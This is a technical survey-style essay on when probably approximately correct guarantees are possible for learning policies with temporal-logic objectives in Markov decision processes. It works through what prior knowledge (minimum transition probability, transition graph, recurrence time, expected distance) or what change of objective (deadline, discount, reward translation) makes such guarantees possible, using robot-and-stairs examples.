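With such a method, the owner can still certify that her policy is near-optimal in some buildings. If the ranges contain the building's true transition probabilities, her policy is ε-optimal there whenever its worst-case probability is within ε of the highest best-case probability of any policy.

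Finding the bounds can be difficult. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problems of solving robust MDPs with ω-regular objectives and solving two-player stochastic games can each be translated into the other in polynomial time. If the robot cannot observe exactly where it is, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy guarantees a given probability of satisfying the objective.

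Many algorithms for robust MDPs approach the answer gradually without showing how far away they still are. For robust MDPs with rewards, Meggendorfer and colleagues provide algorithms that bound this error. The efficient versions mostly assume that the owner knows which next states each action can lead to. However, better computation can't narrow the interval for an empty record, because [0, 1] is already the exact answer.

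### When every place can be reached again

A rare fall matters much less if the robot can return to the landing. Suppose the robot earns one point for each time step it spends off the stairs, and a robot on the stairs returns to the landing with probability 0.2 per step. Each fall then loses it five points on average. If an unseen transition sends the robot down the stairs once in a hundred million steps, it lowers the long-run average by about five points per hundred million steps. The learner can also be certain that a return is possible once it has seen one.

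Tuynman and colleagues use this to learn a near-optimal policy for average reward without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. They assume that the environment is communicating, which means that the robot can get from any state to any other under some policy. The diameter D is the longest expected time the robot needs to get from one state to another when it follows the fastest policy for each pair.

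The Diameter Free Exploration algorithm estimates the diameter D with a generative model. It guesses a travel time W and samples every state-action pair until the error in each estimated next-state distribution, summed over next states, is at most 1/(4W). It then computes the travel times under the most favourable table compatible with the data. If they are all at most W, it accepts the guess. Otherwise, it doubles W and samples more.

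When the algorithm accepts, the error per step multiplied by the length of a trip is small, so true travel times can't be much longer than the computed ones. With high probability, the estimate lies between D and 4D. In a communicating environment, the doubling ends by the time W reaches D.

On M0, which is not communicating, the doubling would never end. The most favourable table could give the unseen exit a probability of 1/(8W), which makes the expected journey 8W steps long. Even the algorithm's approximate estimate of this length exceeds W, so the algorithm would reject every guess.

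Once the algorithm has a bound on D, it can choose a discount factor so close to 1 that a good policy for discounted reward is also ε-optimal for average reward. Leaving out logarithmic factors, with |S| states and |A| actions it needs on the order of

|S||A|D/ε² + |S|²|A|D²

samples. This is not a PAC guarantee with a fixed N, because D can be arbitrarily large in an environment with only two states. Like the robot that waits for an exit in M1 and M2, the algorithm stops in every environment of the permitted class, but after a time that no one can bound in advance.

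The diameter D is often larger than necessary. Earlier algorithms instead used the optimal bias span H, which is the most that the starting state can change the total reward under an optimal policy, after subtracting the long-run average from each step. H is at most D when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an algorithm that knows H may need far fewer samples. But Tuynman and colleagues prove that a learner cannot estimate H reliably within any number of samples that depends only on H, the required precision and confidence, and the numbers of states and actions.

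In the proof's main construction, one policy earns an average of 1/2 and another earns R. If R is slightly below 1/2, the first policy is optimal and H is 1/2. If R is slightly above 1/2, the second is optimal, and H is about R/p because that policy relies on a transition with a small probability p. To estimate H, the learner must determine whether R is above or below 1/2, and the number of samples this takes grows without bound as R approaches 1/2. The learner can find an ε-optimal policy without knowing this, because the two averages are almost equal.

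Learning also takes longer if the robot can reach states only by acting. In another construction, the robot receives a reward of 1 per step in its starting state but leaves with probability 16ε/|A|^(|S|−1) at each step. To return, it must choose the right action |S| − 1 times in a row. A robot that returns only by luck stays away so long that its average reward drops by more than ε. It can't learn the right sequence until it has left, and leaving takes on the order of |A|^(|S|−1)/ε steps, or about ten million for 11 states, four actions and ε = 0.1. With a generative model, it could sample the way back without having to leave first.

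Tuynman and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that doesn't require estimating D. The learner assigns each state a value relative to the others. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current state. If the assigned values are correct, the best action in every state gives the same result, which is the optimal long-run average reward.

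The learner can use confidence intervals for the transition probabilities to bound these results, even when the values are wrong. Taking the best action in each state, the smallest lower bound over all states is a lower bound on what its policy earns, and the largest upper bound is an upper bound on what any policy earns. The learner stops when the two differ by at most ε, which certifies that its policy is within ε of optimal. This certificate is correct with probability at least 1 − δ whichever actions the learner has sampled, though a learner that samples the same action forever may never stop.

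The proof requires an environment in which the best achievable average is the same from every starting state. M1 does not meet this condition. If the robot earns one point per step at the charger, its best average is 1 starting there and 0 starting at the foot of the stairs. The two bounds therefore always differ by at least 1, and a learner following the rule never stops.

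## What prior knowledge makes a guarantee possible, and at what cost?

In M0 the waiting robot ran forever, because no amount of data can rule out a rare exit, but its owner may know enough about the building to do so. If she can assure the designer that the building belongs to a smaller class, a PAC guarantee has to hold only for that class, and the designer can use this knowledge when choosing N. The knowledge helps only if it excludes buildings that are very close to M0 but not identical to it, such as M1 and M2 with p at one in a billion. M0 itself can stay in the class.

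### The smallest transition probability

Suppose the owner knows that every transition has either probability zero or probability at least p_min. If p_min is 0.01, a possible transition goes unobserved in N samples of its state and action with probability at most 0.99^N, which drops below 0.001 at N = 688. A learner that has driven left from the landing 688 times without reaching the charger can rule out this transition with an error probability of at most 0.001. In M0, the learner eventually rules out every exit this way and can then stop, because every policy is optimal when there are no exits. Checking 1,000 transitions with the same total error probability requires only 1,375 samples of each state and action.

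Researchers have used this assumption for over a decade. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, recount that in 2014 Brázdil and colleagues gave a PAC algorithm that uses p_min for reachability without a deadline, and described how to extend it to LTL. Daca and colleagues did the same for LTL properties of Markov chains, which have no choice of actions, and remarked that a statistical guarantee requires some information about the chain. The interval algorithm of Ashok and colleagues also relies on p_min.

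The learner needs accurate estimates of the transition probabilities as well as knowledge of which transitions are possible, because success may depend on the ratio of two small probabilities. Knowing p_min also bounds the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy. By Chernoff's inequality, the observed frequency of a transition with probability p over N samples differs from p by more than a fraction r of p with probability at most 2·exp(−r²Np/3). Since p is at least p_min, the designer can choose N in advance. By Chatterjee's continuity bound for environments with the same graph, a policy that is optimal for sufficiently accurate estimates is near-optimal in the true environment.

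For three states, two actions, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and p_min = 0.01, every relative error must be below about 0.8%, which requires about 30 million samples of each state-action pair. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this number grows as |S|²/(ε² · p_min). The result is a PAC guarantee for any LTL objective, if |S| counts the states of the environment combined with the formula's automaton. For M1 and M2 alone, the lower bound is only 230 samples. Much of the difference arises because the guarantee also covers buildings in which the outcome depends on which of several similarly rare events happens first.

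The owner can't get p_min from data, because the robot's observations can only put an upper limit on it. She has to know how the building came about, as she would for a board game with dice or a network protocol in which devices toss fair coins. If her value is too high, the guarantee fails without warning. Suppose she assumes 0.01 and the true exit probability is 0.0001. The learner then misses the exit in 688 samples with probability 93% and treats it as impossible. If she assumes one in a billion to be safe, the 30 million samples become 300 trillion.

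### End components

An end component is a set of states and actions within which the system can remain forever. The actions never lead out of the set of states, and the robot can use them to get from any of these states to any other. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it.

End components matter because the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form one with probability 1 (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*). A robot that enters a maximal end component and picks at random among the actions that stay there visits every state in it infinitely often. To satisfy "keep returning to the charger", the robot therefore only has to reach a maximal end component that contains the charger and then choose actions this way.

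Overlooking an end component can also prevent a learner's calculations from converging. Palasamudram and colleagues give an example in which the robot can move back and forth between two states, neither of which is the target. The usual algorithm starts with an upper bound of 1 on each state's chance of success and repeatedly replaces it with the highest bound among the states that an action leads to. Because the two states lead to each other, their bounds stay at 1. The starting state's lower and upper bounds settle at 0.5 and 1 and never get closer.

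The remedy is to merge each maximal end component into one state and keep only the actions that leave it. If no action leaves it and it does not contain the target, its upper bound drops to 0. Merging is correct only if the actions that seem to stay inside the component really do. A learner that has missed every exit from the landing in M1 will treat the landing as an end component and conclude that the robot can never reach the charger. The 688 samples are meant to make this mistake unlikely.

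### The transition graph

An owner may know which transitions are possible without knowing how likely they are. M1 and M2 have different graphs, so she can tell them apart without taking any samples. In M1's graph, driving left can lead to the charger but not to the stairs.

This works for every building in which some policy is certain to succeed. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the set of states from which a policy can satisfy a parity objective with probability 1 depends only on the graph, and that fast graph algorithms can compute this set. If the starting state is in the set, the owner can find an optimal policy from the graph alone. From any other state, the highest probability of satisfying the objective equals the highest probability of reaching the set, and the learner needs data to estimate it.

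It also needs an amount of data that nobody can fix in advance. Suppose driving either left or right on the landing can lead to the charger or the stairs. In building A, driving left reaches the charger with probability 2η and the stairs with probability η, and driving right reverses these probabilities. In building B, the directions are swapped. Both buildings have the same graph for every η above zero.

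Whatever the robot does, it leaves the landing with probability 3η at each step. If it was driving left when it left, it reached the charger with probability 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B, and if it was driving right, the two numbers trade places. The satisfaction probabilities of any policy in A and B therefore add up to 1. The best policy in each building succeeds with probability 2/3, so for ε below 1/6 no policy is ε-optimal in both. The impossibility proof now goes through as before, with 3η in place of p, and gives

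N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − 3η)

For δ = 0.05 and η = one in a million, this is about 770,000 samples. The number grows without limit as η shrinks, so an owner who knows the graph still can't get a PAC guarantee.

She can have a certificate. The learner samples the landing and keeps a score, adding one point for each exit that is more likely in A and subtracting one for each that is more likely in B. It stops at 5 and picks A, or stops at −5 and picks B. Each exit points to the right building with probability 2/3, so by the standard gambler's ruin calculation, the learner is wrong with probability 1/(1 + 2⁵), or about 3%. It needs 14 exits on average, which take about 4.7/η samples. The learner doesn't need to know η, and it stops with probability 1 for every η above zero.

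The same idea works in general. The learner samples in rounds of growing size until it has seen every transition in the graph often enough to estimate its probability to the relative accuracy that Chatterjee's bound requires. In the three-state example above, it must see each transition roughly 300,000 times. Without the graph, the learner cannot use this rule because it does not know which transitions to wait for.

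Chatterjee considers the assumption realistic for many systems. A reactive system's state consists of many variables, and its designer typically knows which of them a given step may change, even if the probabilities have to be estimated. This seems right for software, where the code determines which states can follow which. For a physical robot, it is less clear which transitions the graph should include. Perhaps a wheel can break anywhere, so every place has a transition to the foot of the stairs. Every policy is then certain to fall eventually, so all policies are optimal for "never fall" and the guarantee is true but useless. The owner's certificate may be wrong if she leaves out such transitions when they exist, but if she includes one that does not exist, a learner that waits to see every transition will wait forever.

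### A time by which the run has settled

The example with η had no limit on how long the robot may wait on the landing. An owner who knows such a limit can restore the fixed N.

Fu and Topcu (2014) gave an early guarantee of this kind in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*. Their algorithm builds a model of the environment from the transitions it observes, combines it with the formula's automaton and updates its policy as it goes. The number of samples is polynomial in the size of the environment and the automaton, in 1/ε and 1/δ, and in a finite time horizon. According to the published abstract, the final policy is, with high probability, near-optimal from every state.

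Later papers describe this algorithm's assumption differently. Yang and colleagues say it is knowledge of the time until the environment reaches a steady state, while Alur and colleagues and Perez and colleagues say it is knowledge of the transition graph. In their abstract, Fu and Topcu list the time horizon among the quantities in the bound and do not mention the graph. These descriptions are compatible, since an algorithm can use the graph to find the end components and the horizon to limit the number of samples. But buildings A and B show that the graph alone is not enough for a PAC guarantee, which a reader who knew only the description by Alur and colleagues might not realize.

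Perez and colleagues do not require the graph. They define the ε-recurrence time of a policy as the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T visits every state of some recurrent class twice. A recurrent class is a set of states that a run under this policy cannot leave once it enters, and where it keeps returning to every state. The environment's ε-recurrence time is the largest value over all policies that always take the same action in the same state.

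In M1 with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, T is about 230 steps, and the robot spends nearly all of them waiting to leave the landing. In M0 the robot has visited its only recurrent class twice after one step. An owner who knows that T is at most 1,000 can therefore rule out M1 and M2 for every p below about 0.0023, but cannot rule out M0.

The ω-PAC algorithm follows R-MAX, an older algorithm for rewards. It treats a state-action pair as known once it has sampled the pair k times. In its model, known pairs have the observed transition frequencies, and every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state where the objective counts as satisfied. The algorithm computes the best policy for this model, follows it for T steps from the start, updates the counts and repeats. Because the model counts reaching an unknown pair as success, the policy either is already near-optimal or has a good chance of reaching an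 unknown pair within T steps. The algorithm stops when its policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

The threshold is

k = ln(2|S||A|/δ) · |S|²T² / (2ε²)

With this many samples, each estimated probability is within ε/(|S|T) of the true one. As in the coupling argument, errors of that size change the probability of any event in the first T steps by at most about ε. Since T steps usually show where the run will stay, a policy's satisfaction probability differs by at most 3ε between the model and the environment. A policy that is optimal in the model is therefore within 6ε of optimal in the environment. Perez and colleagues show that the current policy fails to be 9ε-optimal on at most |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

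The bound is polynomial but large. To come within 0.1 of optimal in M1 with p = 0.01, the learner has to set ε to 1/60. T rises to about 409, and for δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 15 billion samples of each state and action, 500 times as many as in the calculation with p_min.

Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where a robot has to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. Each move takes the robot in one of two directions, with probability 0.4 each, and otherwise fails. The grid combined with the automaton has 12 states and four actions, and its recurrence time is 19 for ε = 1/20. The formula gives a threshold of about 71 million samples per pair, and the algorithm took about 40 minutes. Every policy it returned was optimal, although the theorem guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of optimal for this ε. In a second experiment, on a chain of eight states,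 far smaller thresholds were usually enough. Perez and colleagues conclude that the bounds can probably be tightened.

The word "twice" in their definition has to mean that the run covers the whole class and then covers it again, which shows the learner a way back to every state. Two visits to each state are not enough, although the proof assumes they are. Suppose a robot starts in a workshop, leaves it for the yard with probability 0.05 at each step, and returns from the yard with probability q. The objective is to visit the workshop infinitely often. With probability 0.9, the robot has been in each place at least twice after about 60 steps, however small q is. If q is one in a billion, the learner will almost certainly not have seen a return by then, so its model will give the objective probability 0 when the true probability is 1, and the bound of 3ε fails. If the run must cover the whole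 class twice, the step in the proof holds, and T grows as q shrinks.

An owner who knows p_min can compute a limit on T, for which Perez and colleagues give the formula

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

For M1 with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 18 million steps, while the true value of T is about 230. The limit also grows exponentially with the number of states. Knowing T from another source therefore helps a great deal, but this is hard because T is a maximum over all policies of the kind considered, including poor ones. An engineer may well know that a robot with a sensible policy settles into its routine within an hour, but she is less likely to know this about a robot that takes a pointless turn at every corner.

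### The distance to the target

For reachability, knowing something about one good policy is enough for a guarantee. Palasamudram and colleagues list expected distance as a usable parameter, which Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee introduced in 2024 as the expected conditional distance. This distance, L, is the average number of steps an optimal policy takes to reach the target, counting only the runs that reach it.

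A limit on L helps because it lets the learner replace "eventually" with "within 2L/ε steps", which gives a finitary objective. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε/2 of the successful runs take longer than 2L/ε steps. So if the optimal policy reaches the target with probability v, it does so within 2L/ε steps with probability at least v − ε/2. The learner can then learn a policy that is within ε/2 of optimal for the finitary objective, and this policy reaches the target with probability at least v − ε. For L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the deadline is 200 steps.

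This also settles the case of the lift and the side room. If the room had a one-in-a-hundred-million exit to the charger, the best policy would take a hundred million steps on average. An owner who knows that L is at most 1,000 can dismiss that possibility. She only needs to know that the best policy does not depend on such a rare exit, not that the room has no exit.

In M1, L is 1/p, so a limit on L excludes small values of p just as p_min does. But L does not depend on rare transitions elsewhere in the building or on slow policies that nobody would use. An owner could plausibly have some idea of how large L is, for instance because another robot has done the job before. That robot's record of successes, however, gives no information about a better policy that it never tried.

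### Objectives that require coming back

The distance L does not help with recurrence objectives, in which a run has to visit a set of states infinitely often. Wagner and colleagues study these objectives with an added constraint. For example, a robot might have to maximise the probability of servicing some machines forever, while ensuring with probability at least 0.9 that it keeps returning to its charging station.

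Under this constraint, an optimal policy may have to remember a random choice. Suppose the robot can wait, or enter a room that leads to the charger or to the stairs with equal probability, and the owner accepts a fall with probability at most 0.1. The robot should then enter with probability 0.2. If it decides anew at every step, with the same chance of entering each time, it will eventually enter with probability 1 unless that chance is zero. It must instead decide at random once, at the start, and keep to that decision. Wagner and colleagues prove that whenever the constraint can be met, some optimal policy makes a single random choice at the start between two policies that depend only on the current state and may themselves be random.

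Their learner has a generative model and draws the same number of samples from every state and action. It records which transitions occurred, computes the maximal end components of this observed graph, and merges each into a single state. In a merged state, the robot can take one of the exits or stay for good, and the end component's contents determine which of the two objectives staying satisfies. This leaves a reachability problem with a constraint, which the learner solves with an existing algorithm for average reward. It then translates the solution into a policy for the original environment.

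For this, the learner needs only the correct maximal end components, not the whole graph. If it misses a transition inside an end component, the component may no longer appear connected. The relevant quantity is p, the smallest non-zero probability of a transition within a maximal end component. If it misses an exit, an action that can leave the component will appear to stay inside it. The relevant quantity is then the transient time B, the longest expected time before a run enters the states it will keep returning to, over all starting states and all policies that always take the same action in the same state. A limit on B rules out actions that leave with a tiny probability, because they would allow a very long wait.

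With N samples of each state and action, the learner finds the correct end components with probability at least

1 − |S|²|A| · exp(−Np) − |S||A| · exp(−N/B)

For ten states, four actions, p = 0.01 and B = 100, about 1,070 samples of each state-action pair reduce the error to 1%. To also find a near-optimal policy, the learner needs on the order of 1/p + B/ε² samples per pair, ignoring logarithmic factors.

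Wagner and colleagues compare this bound with one from Voloshin and colleagues (2022) for the problem without a constraint, 1/p_min + |S|²B/ε⁴, where p_min covers every transition in the environment. With ten states, B = 100 and ε = 0.1, the second term of the 2022 bound is 100 million, compared with 10,000 for Wagner and colleagues. Both bounds omit constants, which could change this ratio but are very unlikely to change which number is larger.

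Wagner and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove the term 1/p for recurrence. Other objectives avoid it: B/ε² samples are enough for plain reachability, and the known bound for average reward has the bias span in place of 1/p. In their example, one action gives the robot a probability of 1/2 of visiting the target infinitely often. Another takes it to a pair of states, one of them a target, where each attempt to return to the target succeeds with probability β. If β is 0, the robot never returns to the target there and should take the first action. If β is positive, however small, it returns infinitely often with probability 1 and should take the second.

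Any learner that guarantees a policy within 1/4 of optimal has to find out which is the case, and this takes about 1/β samples. A limit on B does not help, because every run enters its final set of states within two steps, whatever β is, and the long waits come afterwards, between visits to the target. Mistaking one case for the other would be harmless for a robot that earns a point per visit, since one visit in a million steps is worth almost the same as none, but a recurrence objective depends only on whether the visits ever end.

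The general lower bound covers a family of environments of every size, all with B at most 3. Suppose a learner has a generative model and, in every environment in this family, returns a policy within 1/8 of optimal with probability at least 3/4. In at least one of these environments, it needs on the order of 1/p samples per state-action pair, so the number of samples their algorithm uses cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors. The algorithm takes B as an input but not p, which only determines how many samples are enough. An owner who overestimates p therefore stops sampling too early, without any sign of the error.

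### One building, different quantities

A small variation on M1 shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Driving left leads to the charger with probability 0.1, and driving right leads to the stairs with probability 0.1. The charger now has a front spot, where the robot arrives, and a back spot. Whatever the robot does there, it slides from one spot to the other with probability one in a million per step.

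| What the owner knows | Its value here | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| p_min | one in a million | the slide between the two spots |
| Transition graph | no number | driving left can reach the charger but not the stairs |
| ε-recurrence time for ε = 0.1 | about 4 million steps | covering both spots, then covering them again |
| Expected distance to the charger | 10 steps | the wait on the landing |
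| Transient time B | 10 steps | the wait on the landing |
| Smallest probability p within an end component | one in a million | the slide between the two spots |

If the objective is to reach the charger, the slide is irrelevant. An owner who knows the graph needs no data. An owner who knows that the distance is at most 10 can use a deadline of 200 steps. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the simple method of estimating the whole table then takes about 900 million samples of each state and action. If the owner knows p_min instead, the same method takes about 580 billion, most of which the learner uses to estimate the slide accurately.

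When the objective is to visit the back spot infinitely often, the robot succeeds with probability 1 if the slide is possible and with probability 0 if it is not. The owner cannot tell whether the slide is possible just from knowing that the robot reaches the charger in 10 steps and has then settled. She must know the graph or a lower limit on the slide's probability, or keep watching until she has seen the slide happen in both directions.

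## What is gained and lost by a finite horizon or a discount?

An owner who knows nothing about the building can still get a PAC guarantee if she changes the objective. She can set a deadline of H steps, or she can discount, so that reaching the charger after t steps earns γ^t points instead of one. Both changes work because late events then have little or no effect on a run's score. Nothing after step H counts under the deadline, and with a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 459 contributes less than 1% of the highest possible total.

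### Objectives that a finite beginning nearly settles

In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) turn this observation into a general condition. They treat an objective as a function that gives every infinite run a score, and a policy's value is its expected score. An LTL objective gives only the scores 0 and 1, while discounted reward also gives scores in between.

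An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a length H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective has an algorithm with a PAC guarantee for all environments. The definition does not involve the transition probabilities, so a designer can check the condition from the objective alone.

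If scores can only be 0 or 1, two scores that differ by less than 1 are equal, so a uniformly continuous objective is finitary. Uniform continuity therefore makes no further LTL formulas learnable, but it extends the guarantee to objectives with graded scores.

The proof cuts every run off at step H. For a small error ε′, the designer finds the matching H and replaces everything after step H with an arbitrary fixed ending, such as one state and action repeated forever. The altered run's score is within ε′ of the original and depends only on the first H steps. To turn this score into an ordinary reward, the designer treats the whole history as the current state and sets the reward to zero before step H and to the score at step H. The algorithm by Dann and colleagues for finitary formulas then applies.

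A policy within ε′ of the best for the altered score is within 3ε′ of the best for the original one, because the values of the two policies in the comparison can each be off by ε′. (The paper has 2ε′, which only changes the constant.)

With three states and two actions, there are more than 10^77 histories of 100 steps. The learner does not have to sample them separately, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. If each estimated next-state distribution is off by at most e, then by the T·e bound the expected value of any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on the first H steps is off by at most H·e. So the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with H, although computing the best policy may still be infeasible.

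Yang illustrates the condition in the thesis with a random deadline. Suppose the robot has to reach the charger without falling before a deadline that arrives with probability 1/15 at each step, so on average it is 15 steps away. A run that safely reaches the charger on step 20 scores (14/15)^19, or about 0.27, which is the probability that the deadline has not passed by then. If two runs share their first T steps, their scores differ by at most (14/15)^T, because later steps matter only if the deadline comes after step T. The first 44 steps therefore determine the score to within 0.05.

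The learner can therefore count every deadline after step 44 as a failure, which lowers the score of this run from 0.27 to 0.22. (The short program in Yang's overview instead gives a score of 1 to any run that succeeds before the cutoff, which is too high. The full proof later in the thesis averages over the possible deadlines.)

Continuity ensures that a suitable H exists, and a designer can find it if the objective is also computable. Computable means here that some program reads the run step by step and prints approximations to the run's score, the n-th within 2^(−n) of the true value. The program has read only finitely many steps when it prints the n-th approximation, so later steps cannot change the score by more than twice 2^(−n).

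To find an H that works for every run, the designer tries the program on all possible beginnings of length 1, then of length 2, until reaching a length at which the program never needs another step. The search ends because each step has only finitely many possibilities. Every computable objective is therefore PAC-learnable by a computable algorithm. "Eventually reach the charger" is not computable in this sense. While the robot is still on the landing, the final score could be 0 or 1, so the program can never print a number guaranteed to be within a quarter of that score.

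The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Yang gives the example of an objective that scores 0 for the infinite label sequence abaabaaab..., which adds one more a before each new b, and 1 for every other sequence. This objective is not continuous, because a run can follow the sequence for any number of steps and then depart from it. But in a finite environment, a memoryless policy produces this sequence with probability 0, so a learner can output any such policy without taking a sample. Yang knows of no similar objective in the literature.

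### A slow, sure route and a quick gamble

Discounting can undervalue the best route to the goal when that route is slow. Suppose the charger is behind a door on the landing that opens with probability 0.001 at each step. The robot can wait for the door or jump over the banister. Jumping takes it to the charger on the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise into a pit it can never leave. Waiting reaches the charger with probability 1, so it is the better choice if the goal is to eventually reach the charger.

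If p is the probability that the door opens, waiting earns an expected pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p)) points under a discount factor γ, and jumping earns 0.5γ.

| Discount factor γ | Waiting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.450 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.495 |
| 0.999 | 0.49975 | 0.49950 |
| 0.9999 | 0.909 | 0.49995 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, jumping yields more than five times the discounted reward of waiting. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee for discounted reward will therefore choose jumping with high probability, and more samples make this more likely. The guarantee holds, but the policy's chance of ever reaching the charger is 50 percentage points below the best possible.

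Setting the two expressions equal gives the critical discount factor, (1 − 2p)/(1 − p), above which waiting is the better choice. For small p it is close to 1 − p, so it is about 0.999 for this door and about 0.999999 for a door that opens once in a million steps. Every discount factor below 1 is too low for some p, so an owner who does not know p cannot tell whether hers is high enough.

A deadline also distorts the choice, because with H steps to go, the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. The robot's chance of ever reaching the charger is then 1 − ½ · 0.999^(H−1), which is 55% for a deadline of 100 steps, 82% for 1,000 and 99.7% for 5,000. The loss shrinks gradually as H grows, whereas with a discount it drops from 50 percentage points to zero at the critical value. But the deadline needed still depends on p, since bringing the loss below 0.1 takes about 1.6/p steps,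 or 1,610 for this door.

An objective with a deadline also gives no weight to what happens afterwards. If the objective is to stay off the stairs for 100 steps, the robot may enter a room whose floor is certain to give way on step 101.

Jumping is the right choice for some tasks. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance at each step that the task ends, so a robot whose battery fails with that probability should jump. Discounting is a problem when the owner means "eventually" and discounts only to make the objective learnable. According to Yang, reward functions are often imperfect surrogates for the true objective, which leads to reward hacking, where a policy does well on the surrogate but badly on what the designer wanted.

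Letting rewards depend on earlier events does not solve the problem. A reward machine does this with an automaton that tracks the run, so a reward can depend, for example, on whether a robot has already picked up a parcel. Alur and colleagues give a four-state environment in which no reward machine with a discount works for reachability, the task of reaching a target state. For any choice of rewards and discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which some policy maximizes the expected discounted reward but not the probability of reaching the target.

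In their proof, going left at first leads straight to the target, and going right leads to a side room that the robot never leaves. Correct rewards must favour left by some margin. If left instead fails with a small probability, and the side room leads to the target with a tiny probability per step, going right becomes the better choice because it eventually succeeds with probability 1. But the robot typically stays in the room so long that the early steps, which determine almost all of the discounted reward, look the same as before, so the rewards still favour left. The argument holds even if each reward can depend on the entire history. It shows only that the policy is not exactly optimal. The loss may be small, though it is one half in the example with the door.

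### Translations with a critical parameter

Some translations of LTL into rewards are correct once a parameter λ is close enough to 1. Alur and colleagues describe one that Hahn and colleagues published in 2019. It combines the environment with an automaton, and a run must visit the automaton's accepting states infinitely often to satisfy the formula. After each visit to an accepting state, the robot moves to an artificial final state with probability 1 − λ, and the learner maximises the probability of getting there.

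A run that visits accepting states infinitely often reaches the final state with probability 1. A run with only k visits violates the formula, but it still reaches the final state with probability 1 − λ^k. If λ is close to 1, this probability is small unless k is large.

Suppose the objective is to keep returning to the charger forever, and the robot must choose between two wings of the building. In the east wing, it is immediately locked out of the charging room with probability 0.5, and otherwise it can return forever. In the west wing, it starts at the charger but is locked out for good with probability 0.001 before each further visit. The probability of satisfying the objective is 0.5 in the east wing and 0 in the west wing.

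With λ = 0.99, a robot in the west wing reaches the artificial state with probability (1 − λ)/(1 − 0.999λ), or about 0.91, compared with 0.5 in the east wing. The learner therefore chooses the west wing, even though failure there is certain. This translation overvalues a policy that fails late, unlike the discount, which undervalued a late success. The ranking is right only for λ above about 0.999, and this threshold again depends on a probability the learner does not know.

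A 2020 method by Bozkurt and colleagues uses two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and multiplies all later rewards by γ₁. Every other state gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ₂, where γ₁ < γ₂ < 1. The total reward from k visits to accepting states is at most 1 − γ₁^k, so γ₁ has the same role as λ. The other factor, γ₂, penalises late visits like an ordinary discount. Staying at the charger forever gives a total reward of 1, so the scores for the door and the banister are those in the table with γ₂ in place of γ.

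For each of these translations, every environment and formula have a critical value above which the policies that are optimal for the rewards are also optimal for the formula. This guarantee is weaker than having one value that works for every environment, because the critical value depends on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues report that, in practice, users of Hahn's method pick a large default value. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) names the choice of these parameters and the large number of samples required as obstacles to using such methods. Alur and colleagues left open whether any step-by-step translation of this kind preserves optimal policies without a parameter that depends on the transition probabilities.

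If the designer fixes the parameters, the translated objective is learnable. Yang and colleagues prove this for the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues by showing that it is computable, and they state that the same approach works for Hahn's. A learner can therefore find, with high probability, a near-optimal policy for the translated objective, even when that policy is far from optimal for the formula.

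Moving the discount factor closer to 1 makes such cases rarer but requires more samples. To get within 0.05 of the total score, a learner has to consider about 300 steps with a factor of 0.99 and about 3 billion with 1 − 10⁻⁹. A designer can raise the factor during learning but gives up a fixed N.

Long-run average reward does not penalise late success. Alur and colleagues show that if a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step from the first visit to the target onwards, each policy's average reward equals its probability of reaching the target. This translation is exact and needs no parameter, but long-run average reward is itself not PAC-learnable.

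Average reward also fails for the objective "visit the charger infinitely often". A robot that visits the charger once every million steps satisfies this objective with probability 1, yet its average can be almost the same as if it never visited. A robot that has a 0.99 chance of always being at the charger, and is otherwise locked out, may have a much higher average even though it satisfies the objective with a lower probability. Alur and colleagues use this to prove that no reward machine that uses only the labels works for this objective in every environment. They leave open whether a machine built for the states and actions of one environment could work.

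### Why a step-by-step translation cannot be robust

A learner rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so a useful translation also has to tolerate small errors. Alur and colleagues call a translation robust if, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that every ε′-optimal policy for the new objective becomes an ε-optimal policy for the original one. As mentioned earlier, they prove that no step-by-step translation from safety to discounted reward is robust (Theorem 8).

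The proof again uses the landing where the robot can wait or dash across the stairwell. In the first building, the robot should wait forever, and a dash is certain to fail. The second building's transition probabilities differ from the first's by only a tiny amount d, but there the robot should dash immediately.

A translation is not allowed to depend on the transition probabilities, so it produces the same states, rewards and rule for converting policies back in both buildings. The translated environments differ only in their transition probabilities, and by at most d, because each translated step uses at most one real step.

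Discounted reward is a robust objective, so if d is small enough, a policy that is optimal for the rewards in the second building is ε′-optimal for the rewards in the first. A robust translation would convert this policy into one that is ε-optimal for safety in the first building. But the converted policy must also be optimal for safety in the second building, so it dashes at once, which is certain to fail in the first building.

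Alur and colleagues add that the theorem extends to translations in which each step uses at most a fixed number of real steps. They leave open the case with no such limit. A single translated step might then be "keep driving left until the robot leaves the landing", so the wait would no longer count against the robot. In M0, however, this step would never end. They point out that even if such a translation exists, the time needed to simulate one of its steps may be unbounded.

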